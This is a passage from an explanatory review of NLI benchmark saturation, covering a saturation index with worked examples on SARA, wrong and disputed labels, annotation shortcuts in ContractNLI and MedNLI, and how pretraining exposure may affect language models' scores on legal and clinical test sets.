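| ContractNLI | As above, zero-shot, 4-bit, reasoning on | Gemma-4 26B | 2026 | 81.2% | Baratov and colleagues |
| ContractNLI | As above, "not mentioned" pairs removed | Gemma-4 26B | 2026 | 88.0% | Calculated from Baratov and colleagues |
| ContractNLI | Whole contract, three labels, 200 pairs, reasoning off | Qwen3.5, three sizes | 2026 | 70.5–72.9% | Kumaran and colleagues |
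| SARA entailment | Quoted from earlier papers | GPT-4 | 2023 | 86.8% | Nananukul and colleagues |
| SARA entailment | Direct answering | DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 91.79% | Hu and colleagues, in Kordjamshidi and colleagues |
| SARA entailment | Direct answering, 272 cases | Gemini 3 Pro | May 2026 | 94.85% | Kordjamshidi and colleagues |
| SARA entailment | Direct answering, 272 cases | GPT-4o | May 2026 | 83.46% | Kordjamshidi and colleagues |
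| SARA entailment | Translation to Prolog | Gemini 3 Pro | May 2026 | 86.80% | Kordjamshidi and colleagues |
| NLI4CT, 2024 edition ("BioMedNLI") | Original hypotheses, split unclear | GPT-4o | Oct 2025 | 90.1% | Nananukul and colleagues |
| NLI4CT, 2024 edition ("BioMedNLI") | As above | Llama 3.3 70B | Oct 2025 | 81.2% | Nananukul and colleagues |
| BioNLI | English sample, 32-token answers | Gemini-3-Flash | Aug 2026 | 79.33% | Chen and colleagues |
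| BioNLI | As above | Claude Sonnet 5 | Aug 2026 | 72.67% | Chen and colleagues |

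## When a test set counts as saturated

Researchers call a test set "saturated" in at least three situations: when models have reached human level, when scores are close to the ceiling (the highest score a perfect reader could get), and when the test no longer shows which of the best models is better. A test set can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Human performance is a poor guide to whether a test set is saturated. On NLI4CT, three volunteers matched the official labels 85% of the time, and in a later pilot GPT-4o scored 90.1% on original statements from the 2024 edition. That set is saturated by a human standard, but Llama 3.3 70B scored nine points lower in the same pilot, so the set could still separate models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) leaves human performance out of its definition of saturation for this reason, and adds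 that human scores are often missing or inconsistently measured.

Their definition combines the other two meanings. A test set is saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and approaching the ceiling. If the scores are alike but well below the ceiling, they call the set stagnated. When the top models all score around 70%, they may share a weakness that a new training method will remove, or the test may be too noisy to detect their differences. Models that score just under the ceiling have almost no room to improve. ContractNLI is a small example of stagnation. Three sizes of Qwen3.5 scored within three points of one another at about 71%, although a fine-tuned BERT reaches 87% on the full test set.

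If a test validly measures a skill, saturation may simply mean that models have acquired it.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the definition into a number between 0 and 1. They start with the scores of the five best models, written as fractions, with s₁ for the highest and s₅ for the fifth. Each score has a standard error, which is roughly how much it would vary if the test's creators had happened to write a different set of similar items:

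SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff ), with n_eff = n^α

Here n is the number of test items and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 1, this is the textbook formula. Akhtar and colleagues use α = 0.5, which replaces the number of items with its square root, so a test of 400 items counts as if it had 20.

The next step is the standard error of the gap between the first and fifth models:

SE_Δ = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff )

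Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the normalised range, R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE_Δ. A small R means that the gap is no bigger than chance could produce. Finally, the index is

S = exp(−R²)

which equals 1 when the first and fifth models tie and falls towards 0 as they separate. Akhtar and colleagues call a value below 0.01 very low saturation, 0.01 to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or more very high.

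A test set with S at 0.2 falls in the "low" saturation band, even though the gap between its first and fifth models can still be within the range of chance. By the usual 95% standard, two scores differ reliably when R is above 1.96, which corresponds to S below about 0.02.

The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It uses the highest score any model has reached as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top model is at the ceiling by definition. Akhtar and colleagues chose this approach because reliable ceilings are rarely available, and they accept that the index can be high even when performance is low. LiveBench, a general test, has an index of 0.99 with top scores of only about 79%.

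### The index applied to SARA

In Kordjamshidi and colleagues' direct-answering results on 272 entailment cases from SARA, for example, the best model scored 0.9485 and the fifth-best scored 0.9265, a difference of six cases.

With α = 0.5, the 272 cases count as √272, or about 16.5. The calculation then runs as follows:

- s₁(1 − s₁) = 0.9485 × 0.0515 = 0.0488
- s₅(1 − s₅) = 0.9265 × 0.0735 = 0.0681
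- SE_Δ = √(0.1169 / 16.5) = 0.084
- R = 0.022 / 0.084 = 0.26
- S = exp(−0.26²) = 0.93

That is very high saturation. With the same models and answers but α = 1, all 272 cases count. The standard error falls to 0.021, R rises to 1.06 and S falls to 0.32, only just inside the moderate band.

Whether the test set counts as saturated can change with α, because α sets how much evidence each test item provides. A gap of 2.2 points is small next to its standard error of 8.4 points at α = 0.5, but about as large as its standard error at α = 1. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 multiplies R² by the square root of n, and the exponential in the last step magnifies the difference.

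Akhtar and colleagues chose α = 0.5 because their test sets range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with α = 1 the largest would look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. That adjustment is sensible for comparing tests of very different sizes, but it doesn't estimate the real uncertainty in a SARA score. Nothing about SARA suggests that its 272 cases contain only 16 cases' worth of information. For a single test set, α = 1 is closer to ordinary statistical practice.

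Even at α = 1, though, SARA doesn't separate its five best models. Its R of 1.06 is well below 1.96, so the gap between first and fifth could easily be chance, whether the test's saturation is labelled "very high" or "moderate".

Akhtar and colleagues publish enough detail on five test sets to repeat the comparison:

| Test set | Subject | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | S at α = 0.5 | S at α = 1 (calculated) |
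|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA entailment | Tax statutes | 272 | 2.2 | 0.93 (calculated) | 0.32 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | Mixed | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

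LiveCodeBench moves from high saturation to very low. Only 18.3% of the 60 test sets in the study stay in the same band when α changes from 0.5 to 1. The order of the test sets is much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two settings (1 would mean an identical order). Akhtar and colleagues say that most moves are to a neighbouring band, but four of the six sets in the table move further. The index is therefore better for comparing how saturated test sets are than for deciding whether any one of them is saturated.

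Other researchers have started to use the default settings. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the index to seven tests of writing, with five models and α = 0.5.

A small test can look saturated when it isn't, as SARA's questions about the amount of tax owed show. Kordjamshidi and colleagues report a top score of 82.29% and a fifth-best of 72.92% for direct answering, counting only exactly correct amounts. These percentages are consistent with a test of 96 questions. At α = 0.5 the index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation, even though the best model got 17 of the 96 wrong and a logic program can answer all of them. With so few questions, a nine-point gap could be due to chance. At α = 1 the index is 0.09.

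A test that can't rank the leading models may still be useful for rougher comparisons. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of problems in evaluating language models, makes this point about the index, describing a saturated test as a possible "coarse filter". SARA entailment still separates a strong model from a weaker one. Gemini 3 Pro answered 31 more cases correctly than GPT-4o, a gap of more than four standard errors at α = 1.

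### Results for 60 test sets

Akhtar and colleagues took most of their 60 text-only test sets from the evaluation reports of large AI developers and from highly cited papers. The list includes *LegalBench*, which contains versions of SARA and ContractNLI, but it doesn't include either original or NLI4CT. A team of 23 researchers recorded each set's top five scores, age, size, format and authorship.

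They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, 14 of them very high. These counts depend on α = 0.5. They then looked for properties associated with saturation, first testing each one alone and then most of them together in a regression, which estimates each property's effect while allowing for the others.

| Property | Simple comparison | After allowing for age or other properties |
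|---|---|---|
| Age | 42.9% of sets under two years old are saturated, 54.5% of those over five; not statistically significant | Among the most consistent effects |
| Number of test items | Larger sets are less saturated | Among the most consistent effects |
| Expert authorship | Less saturated than crowdsourced sets | Still lower at similar ages, but not named among the consistent effects |
| Private test data | No clear difference | No reliable association |
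| Several languages | Less saturated than English-only sets | Mostly explained by these sets being younger |
| Citations | Highly cited sets are more saturated | Not significant (p = 0.12) |
| Open-ended answers | No clear difference from multiple choice | No reliable association |

Test-set age and size have the most robust associations with saturation. The association with size results partly from the index's formula. More items mean a smaller standard error, a larger R and a lower index, even if the models' scores stay the same. If SARA had 10,000 cases and the same top scores, its index at α = 0.5 would fall from 0.93 to 0.66. The finding is still useful to test designers, because more items make it easier to tell models apart, but it doesn't show that large tests are harder for models.

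Age may matter because developers have had longer to tune their models to an old test, and because its items have had longer to spread into training data. Akhtar and colleagues favour this kind of explanation but say their analysis can't identify the cause. Older tests may also be easier, since their creators wrote them to challenge weaker models.

Akhtar and colleagues have limited evidence for their conclusion that hiding test items doesn't appear to prevent saturation. They count only four private sets among the 60, though in another copy of the conference paper they count eight. With so few, they could miss even a substantial benefit from secrecy. The finding is a reason not to rely on secrecy alone, but it is little help in judging whether leaked answers raise scores on a particular public test such as SARA.

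Akhtar and colleagues describe the effect of expert authorship more confidently in their abstract than in their analysis. They note that several expert-written sets, including ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult language tasks), have stayed unsaturated for years. But they acknowledge that age remains a confounding factor, since the crowdsourced sets are older on average. Experts also wrote SARA, and its index at the default setting is 0.93.

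### Wrong labels and the ceiling

Wrong labels lower the score that a perfect reader can get on a test set. If 5% of the labels in a two-label test are wrong, that reader scores 95%, and a model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong labels. It might match them by luck, or because it has learned the annotators' habits from training examples.

Faulty answer keys are common enough to matter, because they can make scores level off well before models run out of room to improve. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 test sets they studied, though that category includes contamination and ambiguity as well as wrong labels. They also cite OpenAI's report on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. In many of the tasks that models often failed, the checks rejected working solutions.

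In NLI, a label can also be disputed without being wrong. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) measured how often this happens. They collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 items from SNLI and MNLI, a similar set drawn from more varied texts. They did the same for 1,532 items from αNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. The resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, has 464,500 labels. The best models of the time were almost perfect on items where people agreed and barely better than guessing on items where they didn't. Most of the models' common errors were on the disputed items.

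In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in larger models. They reviewed 40 MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B had got wrong and found that all were open to some interpretation. In one example, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's", and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like working on Liddy's campaign the best. Of 100 people, 66 chose entailment, 32 neutral and 2 contradiction. The official label is neutral, perhaps because there could have been a third campaign. The model chose entailment, as most people did, and was marked wrong.

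Disputed labels can also raise a model's score. In another example, the premise is "Sorry but that's how it is", and the hypothesis is that this is how things are and there are no apologies about it. The model earned a point for choosing the official label, contradiction, although more people chose entailment (48) than contradiction (40).

Madaan and colleagues then replaced the official labels with the majority choice of the 100 people. This changed 32% of the labels in the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, 25% in the SNLI part and 11% in the αNLI part. Those rates don't apply to the full MNLI and SNLI sets, because the ChaosNLI items are considerably harder than average. The effect on scores was mixed:

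| Model | MNLI items, official labels | MNLI items, majority labels | αNLI items, official labels | αNLI items, majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7% | 67.5% | 86.4% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 69.7% | 85.5% | 86.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.0% | 51.5% | 82.4% | 81.6% |

On MNLI, the larger models scored up to ten points higher with the new labels than with the official ones. But even with the new labels, the 405B model disagreed with the majority on 30% of items, so poor labels explain only part of its errors. On αNLI, the 70B and 405B models both scored about 86%, and Madaan and colleagues describe the set as close to saturated because the larger model did no better. Relabelling barely changed the αNLI scores, which suggests that the official labels weren't what limited them.

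These were base models from 2023 and 2024, tested before the training that turns them into chat assistants, so their scores don't show what current systems can do. But the human disagreement doesn't depend on the model. If 48 people in 100 choose one label and 40 choose another, any answer will differ from the choice of at least 52 of them.

### Mistakes and legitimate disagreement

A test's creators can correct a mistaken label, but it is less clear what they should do about a reasonable difference of opinion. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to tell the two apart. Annotators first labelled 500 MNLI items and gave a reason for each label, producing 1,933 explanations. They then judged whether each reason supported its label. The method treats a label with a valid reason as legitimate, even if most annotators chose another, and a label with no valid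 reason as an error. GPT-4 was the best automatic system at finding the errors, but it did worse than people. *EVADE* (2025) extends the method by having language models write and check the explanations.

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) sorts the causes of disagreement into ten categories under three headings: uncertainty about what a sentence means, gaps in the instructions, and annotator behaviour. Some of these causes also apply to the specialist sets. NLI4CT makes a closed-world assumption about things a trial report doesn't mention, and readers who haven't been told this have a gap in their instructions. NLI4CT's drug-dose example resembles the paper's category of inferences that are likely but not certain.

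Some researchers would give up the single correct label. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that variation between readers is a normal part of understanding language and that NLI tests should represent it. The paper draws on 2019 work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski. According to *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020), that work found inherent disagreement on particular items in five popular NLI sets that had reported high overall agreement. The argument is strong for captions and snippets of conversation but weaker for SARA, where the Prolog version reproduces every official answer. SARA's ceiling should therefore be close to 100%, and the best model's 14 errors are more likely to be real errors than disagreements over the label.

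### MedNLI's single labels

MedNLI's ceiling is much harder to estimate because Romanov and Shivade, citing limits on time and money, collected only one label for each pair in the final set. That label is the one the clinician had in mind when writing the hypothesis, and no second clinician checked it.

The best evidence on MedNLI's label quality comes from its pilot study, in which two radiologists wrote hypotheses and then labelled each other's. Their agreement across 552 pairs had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, which means they gave the same answer on about 85% of pairs if the three labels were equally common. At that rate, a second clinician would disagree with the label on roughly 200 of the 1,422 test pairs.

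A perfect reader would probably score above 85%, since the original writer was right in some disputes. If the two radiologists made mistakes equally often and independently, each would have been right about 92% of the time, which is a rough estimate of the ceiling. This estimate assumes that the two pilot annotators were typical of the four clinicians who wrote the final set and that every dispute has a right answer.

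Most of the pilot disagreements were between "definitely true" and "maybe true". One clinician would label a statement by what is generally the case, while the other thought of exceptions, such as a patient who was lying or pregnant. A model that confuses entailment with neutral on MedNLI may therefore do no worse than a second clinician. If it confuses either label with contradiction, it is more likely to have made a real mistake.

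## Tasks that need little reasoning

One explanation for high scores is that the items require little reasoning. If a model can get most of them right by finding a single sentence or guessing the most common answer, its score is weak evidence that it can reason about contracts, statutes or clinical trials. Nananukul and colleagues write that the scores in their pilot may be high because the tasks were "inadequately complex" or because the material was in the models' pretraining data.

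The rival explanation for high scores is that models have become better at understanding text. A 2026 model may understand more of an item's text than a 2018 classifier did, and then its high score is deserved. A strong model's score can't distinguish these explanations, but testing a crude method on the same items can help, because a method that cannot reason succeeds only where reasoning isn't needed.

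### Shortcuts in ContractNLI

A shortcut is a pattern in a dataset that lets a model predict the label without the intended reasoning. ContractNLI has one by design, because it pairs the same 17 hypotheses with every contract, and the contracts are non-disclosure agreements, which tend to resemble one another. Koreeda and Manning tested a baseline that predicts the most common label for each hypothesis without using the contract's text. It was correct for 67.4% of pairs, compared with 46.3% for always predicting "entailment".

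They also tried several methods that use more of the input:

| What the method uses | Accuracy | F1 for contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| The most common label for each hypothesis | 67.4% | 0.083 |
| Counts of the words in the contract | 73.3% | 0.197 |
| The contract, with a meaningless symbol in place of each hypothesis (BERT-large) | 84.9% | 0.303 |
| The contract and the hypothesis (BERT-large) | 87.5% | 0.357 |

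The word-count method ignores word order, so it can't represent who owes a duty to whom, yet it gets almost three-quarters of the pairs right. More surprisingly, accuracy fell by less than three points when Koreeda and Manning replaced each hypothesis with a symbol and fine-tuned BERT again (third row). The classifier could learn what each symbol stood for from 423 labelled contracts, so it could do well without interpreting the 17 hypotheses as sentences.

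A zero-shot model can't learn symbols this way because it sees no labelled contracts, but it may know from pretraining what these agreements usually provide. Someone who has read a hundred of them would guess, usually correctly, that the recipient may share information with employees. Such knowledge alone could score roughly 67.4% at most, since Koreeda and Manning chose the labels knowing the answers. Gemma-4 26B, the best zero-shot model in the 2026 results on the full test set, scored 81.2%, almost 14 points higher.

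That margin shrinks if the evaluator drops the pairs labelled "not mentioned". In Koreeda and Manning's version with only entailments and contradictions, the per-hypothesis guess scored 81.4%. Gemma's accuracy on those pairs works out at 88.0%, less than seven points higher, though the two figures use slightly different averaging.

### Words that give away the label in MedNLI

MedNLI has thousands of different hypotheses, so no one can guess the usual answer to each. Its shortcut is in the wording. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, trained fastText, a simple word-based classifier, on the hypotheses alone. It never saw a premise, and it still reached an F1 of 62.6 on the test set, where guessing gives 33.3. Romanov and Shivade had already reported 61.9 for a similar classifier when they released the dataset, but they hadn't looked for the cause. (The F1 here pools all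 three labels, which makes it the same as accuracy.)

The cause is probably that clinicians wrote each hypothesis to fit a label, and they fell into habits. Herlihy and Rudinger found three:

- For a true statement, clinicians often restated something from the premise in more general terms, such as "antibiotic" for clindamycin. Words like "possible" and "comorbidities" were also more common here.
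- For a statement that might be true, they often named a common condition or a plausible cause, such as obesity or smoking.
- For a false statement, they often said that the patient was well, with phrases like "normal breathing" and "no history of falls".

The third habit, claiming that something is normal, is the strongest clue to a pair's label. Of the pairs that fitted it, 83.8% were contradictions, whereas 57.8% of the pairs that named a probable cause were neutral and 45.2% of the generalisations were entailments. The premises come from the notes of intensive-care patients, so such a claim is likely to be false. The classifier found 73% of the contradictions and 54% of the entailments.

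No single word accounts for much of the classifier's accuracy. "Smoking", the most frequent word on the published lists, appears in 0.42% of the neutral hypotheses in the training set, or about 16 of 3,744. The classifier has to combine many weak clues, which a person skimming the data could easily miss.

Herlihy and Rudinger used an automatic filter, AFLite, to separate easy items from hard ones. AFLite trains 64 simple classifiers on random parts of the data and tests them on the rest. Items that the classifiers label correctly more than 75% of the time go into the easy set, up to 500 at a time, and the process repeats on what remains. On the hard test items, the score of the classifier trained without premises fell from 0.63 to 0.40, barely above the 0.37 for always choosing the most common label.

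The filter causes some of that fall, because it keeps the items that simple classifiers like fastText get wrong. The published scores imply that only about a tenth of the test items are in the hard set. FastText did worse on the full test set (0.51) when it was given the premise as well as the hypothesis, so it clearly wasn't comparing the two. The hard set would be more informative as a test of a language model that can compare them, and Herlihy and Rudinger released the item numbers so that others could run such tests.

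### Answering without the document

With a language model, a researcher can check for shortcuts without training a new classifier. In input ablation, the researcher removes part of the input, usually the document, and asks the same question again. If accuracy hardly drops, the model can answer from the hypothesis and its general knowledge. The result is easiest to interpret when the researcher also reports the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

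Nananukul and colleagues ran this comparison with six models, from Mistral 7B to DeepSeek-R1. They used hypotheses that GPT-4o had rewritten to contain a negation, a condition or an exception, so the results can't show how many of the original items a model could answer without the document.

| Set (rewritten hypotheses) | Without the document: range | Average | With the document: range | Average |
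|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContractNLI | 32.4–54.4% | 41.7% | 39.0–70.1% | 58.1% |
| SARA | 56.3–65.1% | 60.3% | 59.4–65.5% | 62.6% |
| BioMedNLI | 52.0–57.0% | 54.6% | 61.0–76.0% | 67.6% |

On BioMedNLI, which has two labels, the models did little better than chance without a trial report. On ContractNLI, DeepSeek-R1 reached 54.4% without the contract, well above the one in three expected from random guessing. But Nananukul and colleagues don't report how common each label is after rewriting, so always choosing the most common label might have scored about as well.

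On SARA, supplying the document raised the average by just over two points, and two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, did better without it (by 2.3 and 5.4 points, which could be chance with 261 items). Nananukul and colleagues describe the document as the "domain-expert guidelines", which for SARA means the statute. The small average gain suggests that the models had little need for the statute, but they may still have relied on knowledge of the law rather than cues in the wording. If the facts of the case stayed in the prompt, a model could have applied tax rules it remembered from pretraining.

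The scores with the statute were also so low that removing it could hardly lower them. DeepSeek-R1 got 65.5% on the rewritten SARA hypotheses, while other researchers measured 91.79% on the originals. The rewriting either made the items much harder or left some with wrong labels, though the team checked 100 items per set by hand and found them sound. Either way, the SARA row is better evidence about the rewritten items than about the original test.

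A simple guess is less useful on SARA than on ContractNLI. SARA's cases come in pairs with opposite answers, so a model that always gives the same answer for a subsection will be right only half the time.

### Yes-or-no questions and tax amounts in SARA

SARA's yes-or-no cases and its tax-amount questions rely on the same statutes, so comparing them shows how much the answer format matters. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested twelve models on both.

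| Model | Yes or no | Yes or no, corrected for guessing | Exact tax owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.85% | 89.7% | 81.25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.75% | 87.5% | 82.29% |
| o4-mini | 93.75% | 87.5% | 59.38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.01% | 86.0% | 69.79% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.66% | 71.3% | 41.67% |
| GPT-4o | 83.46% | 66.9% | 10.42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83.7% | 67.4% | 8.3% |

The twelve models' scores differ by at most about 11 points on the yes-or-no cases and 74 points on the amounts. GPT-4o seems competent at reading tax law when judged by the yes-or-no cases, but very poor at it when judged by the amounts.

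One SARA case, which appears in the paper's appendix in several near-identical wordings, shows how this can happen. Alice is entitled to an exemption under section 151(b) for 2015, and no other taxpayer is entitled to a deduction for her that year. The hypothesis is that her exemption amount under section 151(d)(1) is $0, and the label is contradiction.

A model can earn the point for this question in three ways. It can guess, with an even chance of being right. It can infer, without finding the amount, that it must be more than zero because Alice has an exemption and nobody else claims her. Or it can work out the amount by looking up the figure in the statute and checking whether another rule changes it, then compare the result with $0.

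If the question were how much tax Alice owes, the model would need the exact amount of the exemption, because the exemption reduces her taxable income. If it left out $1,000 of the exemption and her top rate were 28%, its answer would be $280 too high. Kordjamshidi and colleagues accept only the exact dollar amount, so the model gets no credit for the steps it did correctly and is very unlikely to guess the right answer.

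Guessing explains part of the gap between the columns. Suppose a model works out a share k of the yes-or-no answers and guesses the rest at random. Its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2a − 1. For GPT-4o that is 2 × 0.8346 − 1, or 66.9%. The correction is crude, since partial reasoning isn't random guessing, but it still leaves a gap of more than 56 points for GPT-4o and about five points for GPT-5.1.

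The amount questions also take more steps, and errors accumulate. If an answer needs ten independent steps, a model that gets 98% of steps right will answer 82% of the questions correctly, and one that gets 80% right will answer 11% correctly. Those figures are close to the scores of GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. The number of steps varies from case to case, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a large gap on the amounts can come from a much smaller difference in accuracy per step. The exact-dollar rule also widens the gap, since GPT-4o would presumably have scored higher under SARA's more lenient original rule.

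GPT-4o's weakness seems to be in calculating the tax rather than reading the cases. Its score on the amounts rose from 10.42% when it answered directly to 82.3% when it translated the cases into Prolog and a logic program did the calculation. GPT-5.1 gained only about a point from the same arrangement (82.29% to 83.33%), because it could already do most of the calculations itself.

Models with similarly high yes-or-no scores on SARA can differ widely in their ability to apply several rules at once. GPT-5.1 and o4-mini both score 93.75% on the yes-or-no cases, but their scores for calculating amounts are 23 points apart.

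### Finding a passage and combining rules

The main difficulty in many ContractNLI items is finding the relevant text. Most entailments and contradictions rest on one or two passages, although a few need as many as nine. To test how much the search matters, Koreeda and Manning gave BERT only the correct passages to classify as entailment or contradiction. The smaller BERT model's accuracy rose from 88.3% to 91.8%, and its F1 for contradictions rose from 0.490 to 0.657. The larger model gained a point in accuracy, and its F1 for contradictions rose by a similar amount to the smaller model's. Given the right passages, even a small language model from 2018 can usually tell entailment from contradiction.

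Exceptions are harder, because a reader has to combine them with the rule they limit. Koreeda and Manning compared pairs that had the more common label for their hypothesis with pairs that had the rarer one. When the exception was in the same passage as the rule, their best BERT model got 92% of the common-label pairs right and 40% of the rare-label pairs. When the exception was elsewhere in the contract, it got 90% and 0%. This is what one would expect from a classifier that defaults to the more common label when the text gets complicated. But the evidence is thin because, judging by the published percentages, the first group had about five rare-label pairs and the second had two or three.

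BERT did as well on pairs whose answer depended on a term defined elsewhere in the contract, such as "Representatives", as it did on other pairs. But every pair of this kind had the more common label, so BERT could have been right without using either the definition or the passage containing the term.

NLI4CT has a more detailed breakdown. For their 2025 study of prompting, Jullien and colleagues had a domain expert mark each of the 500 test items with the kinds of reasoning it needs, up to four per item and 1.6 on average. The table gives F1 scores for four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) after fine-tuning, averaged over five prompts, and for GPT-4o mini when told to reason step by step.

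| Kind of reasoning | Items | Example | Small models | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching equivalent terms | 223 | "Cis/Gem" is a platinum-based treatment | 0.614 | 0.778 |
| Comparing two numbers | 148 | A reading of 28 is below 30 | 0.663 | 0.824 |
| Clinical reasoning | 131 | Vomiting isn't "controlled" if the patient needed a rescue drug | 0.614 | 0.788 |
| Looking for expected evidence | 121 | A trial with two cohorts would list them | 0.653 | 0.809 |
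| Multi-step calculation | 95 | Working out doses from body weight | 0.579 | 0.810 |
| World knowledge | 84 | A minimum age of 18 excludes children | 0.612 | 0.772 |

The small models were best at comparing two stated numbers and worst at calculations with several steps. Fine-tuning also helped least with those calculations, raising F1 by 0.028, compared with 0.106 for expected evidence. That fits the idea that training on examples mostly teaches models the simpler patterns. Matching equivalent terms is the most common kind of reasoning and applies to almost half the items, while fewer than one in five need a multi-step calculation.

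GPT-4o mini scored about equally well on every type of item. With 95 calculation items, chance could move a score by several points either way, so the differences in its column mean little. But when the prompt had it draft, criticise and revise an answer, its calculation score fell to 0.652, while its comparison score rose slightly to 0.841. Only one expert assigned the labels, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have sorted the items differently.

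The same study has evidence against the idea that NLI4CT needs little reasoning. GPT-4o mini labelled 64.4% of the test items correctly when it had to answer straight away, and 80.0% when it could write out its reasoning first. If most items only required spotting a phrase, the written reasoning shouldn't have helped so much. The 64.4% is also far below the 85.6% that Nananukul and colleagues reported for the same model with basic prompting, which is another reason to doubt that their pilot used comparable items.

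### Whether language models use the shortcuts

An easy item can still be valid. A lawyer reviewing a non-disclosure agreement wants to know whether the client must return documents when the agreement ends, and a program that reliably finds the clause is useful even if a trainee could find it too. Using the same hypotheses for every contract makes the test realistic but also makes the answers easier to guess. Guessing the usual answer would not help a lawyer, who needs to notice unusual contracts, and it rarely identifies contradictions (F1 of 0.083).

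The existence of a shortcut does not prove that a language model uses it. The fastText classifier learned which words predict MedNLI's labels from 11,232 labelled training pairs. A zero-shot model has had no such training, unless the pairs leaked into its pretraining data, and has little reason to connect "smoking" with the neutral label. It might still exploit part of the pattern, since general knowledge is enough to doubt that an intensive-care patient's results are all normal.

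Scoring a model only on items where a shortcut gives the wrong answer can show whether it relies on that shortcut. In ContractNLI, the shortcut is to give each hypothesis its most common label, which is wrong for about 680 of the 2,091 test pairs. Gemma-4 26B got about 1,698 pairs right. Even if those included all of the roughly 1,409 pairs with the most common label, it must have got at least 289 of the others right, or 42%. It therefore did more than guess the most common label, though that label may still have influenced many of its answers.

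### The case for better reading

SARA's tax questions provide the clearest evidence of real improvement. On the same questions with the same statutes, GPT-4o gets about one in ten tax amounts exactly right and GPT-5.1 gets more than eight in ten. Guessing and half-finished calculations can't explain that rise. Leaked answers could explain some of it, but easy items can't explain GPT-5.1's score.

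Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, is more sceptical about NLI in general. He argues that language models do well on test sets like those they know but quickly get worse on unfamiliar ones, which suggests pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning. This is a serious objection to the explanation that models have become better at reading, because a model that has learned to read contracts should be able to handle a new collection of them.

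But a lower score on an unfamiliar test set can have other causes. Test sets can label the same situation differently, as NLI4CT and ContractNLI do for statements that the text doesn't address. A model that has learned one convention will lose points under the other even if it interprets the text correctly. Lappin's argument is strongest when the labels mean the same thing in both sets and the model has been given the labeling rules.

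There is also some evidence that skill gained from fine-tuning transfers to other tasks. Jullien and colleagues fine-tuned their four small models on NLI4CT alone, then tested them on MedNLI and on a task of matching patients to trials, both reduced to two labels. F1 rose in 24 of 32 combinations of model, prompt and test, and fell by up to six points in the other eight. With step-by-step prompting, Llama 3.2 3B rose from 0.427 to 0.624 on MedNLI. All its answers were valid labels before and after fine-tuning, so better formatting doesn't explain the gain. These results are modest, since Llama started below chance and none of the fine-tuned models scored above 0.66 on either task.

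The two explanations also lead to different predictions about what happens when someone changes the incomes or the rates. A model that has become better at applying tax rules should still get the right answer, whereas a model that relies on the usual answer will do worse whenever the change makes that answer wrong.

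## What models learn in pretraining from public contracts, statutes and trial reports

What models read in training may explain some of their high scores. Pretraining exposure means that a model has seen a test's source texts, subject matter or question format, but not its labelled items. A model might have learned the text of a tax code section, the use of a drug or, from thousands of unrelated sentences, how to choose between "entailment" and "contradiction". Whether this makes a score misleading depends on the purpose of the test. Remembered tax law is legitimate in a test of tax expertise, but SARA is meant to test whether a program can apply the rules it is given.

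### Source texts

The source texts of ContractNLI, SARA and NLI4CT are public. As Blair-Stanek and colleagues note, nobody can copyright a US federal statute, so the tax code appears on many websites. Pretraining data drawn from a large part of the web probably includes some of these texts.

Contracts don't come with labels, though, so a model that has seen a non-disclosure agreement before must still work out whether the recipient may keep copies. Familiarity might help it find the clause, but any resulting gain in score would reflect a flaw in the test, because a lawyer's next contract will usually be one the model hasn't seen. Remembering a statute is more useful because, as Koreeda and Manning point out, a hypothesis about statute law has a single right answer.

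Memorizing a trial report could even lower a model's score. Under NLI4CT's closed-world assumption, a model that uses a memorized detail from another section of the report could predict entailment for a statement labeled as a contradiction.

Madaan and colleagues found some evidence that seeing a test's premises in training makes little difference to a model's scores. They trained two models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so they could search the training data. For each test item, they measured how much of the text fell within eight-token sequences that also appeared in the training data. Large parts of SNLI, MNLI and αNLI overlapped with the training data, but leaving out the overlapping items hardly changed the scores. They suspect that the overlap came from premises taken from public texts. Those premises are short and everyday, so the result may not carry over to SARA,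 where every case relies on the same nine sections of law.

### How well GPT-3 knew the tax code

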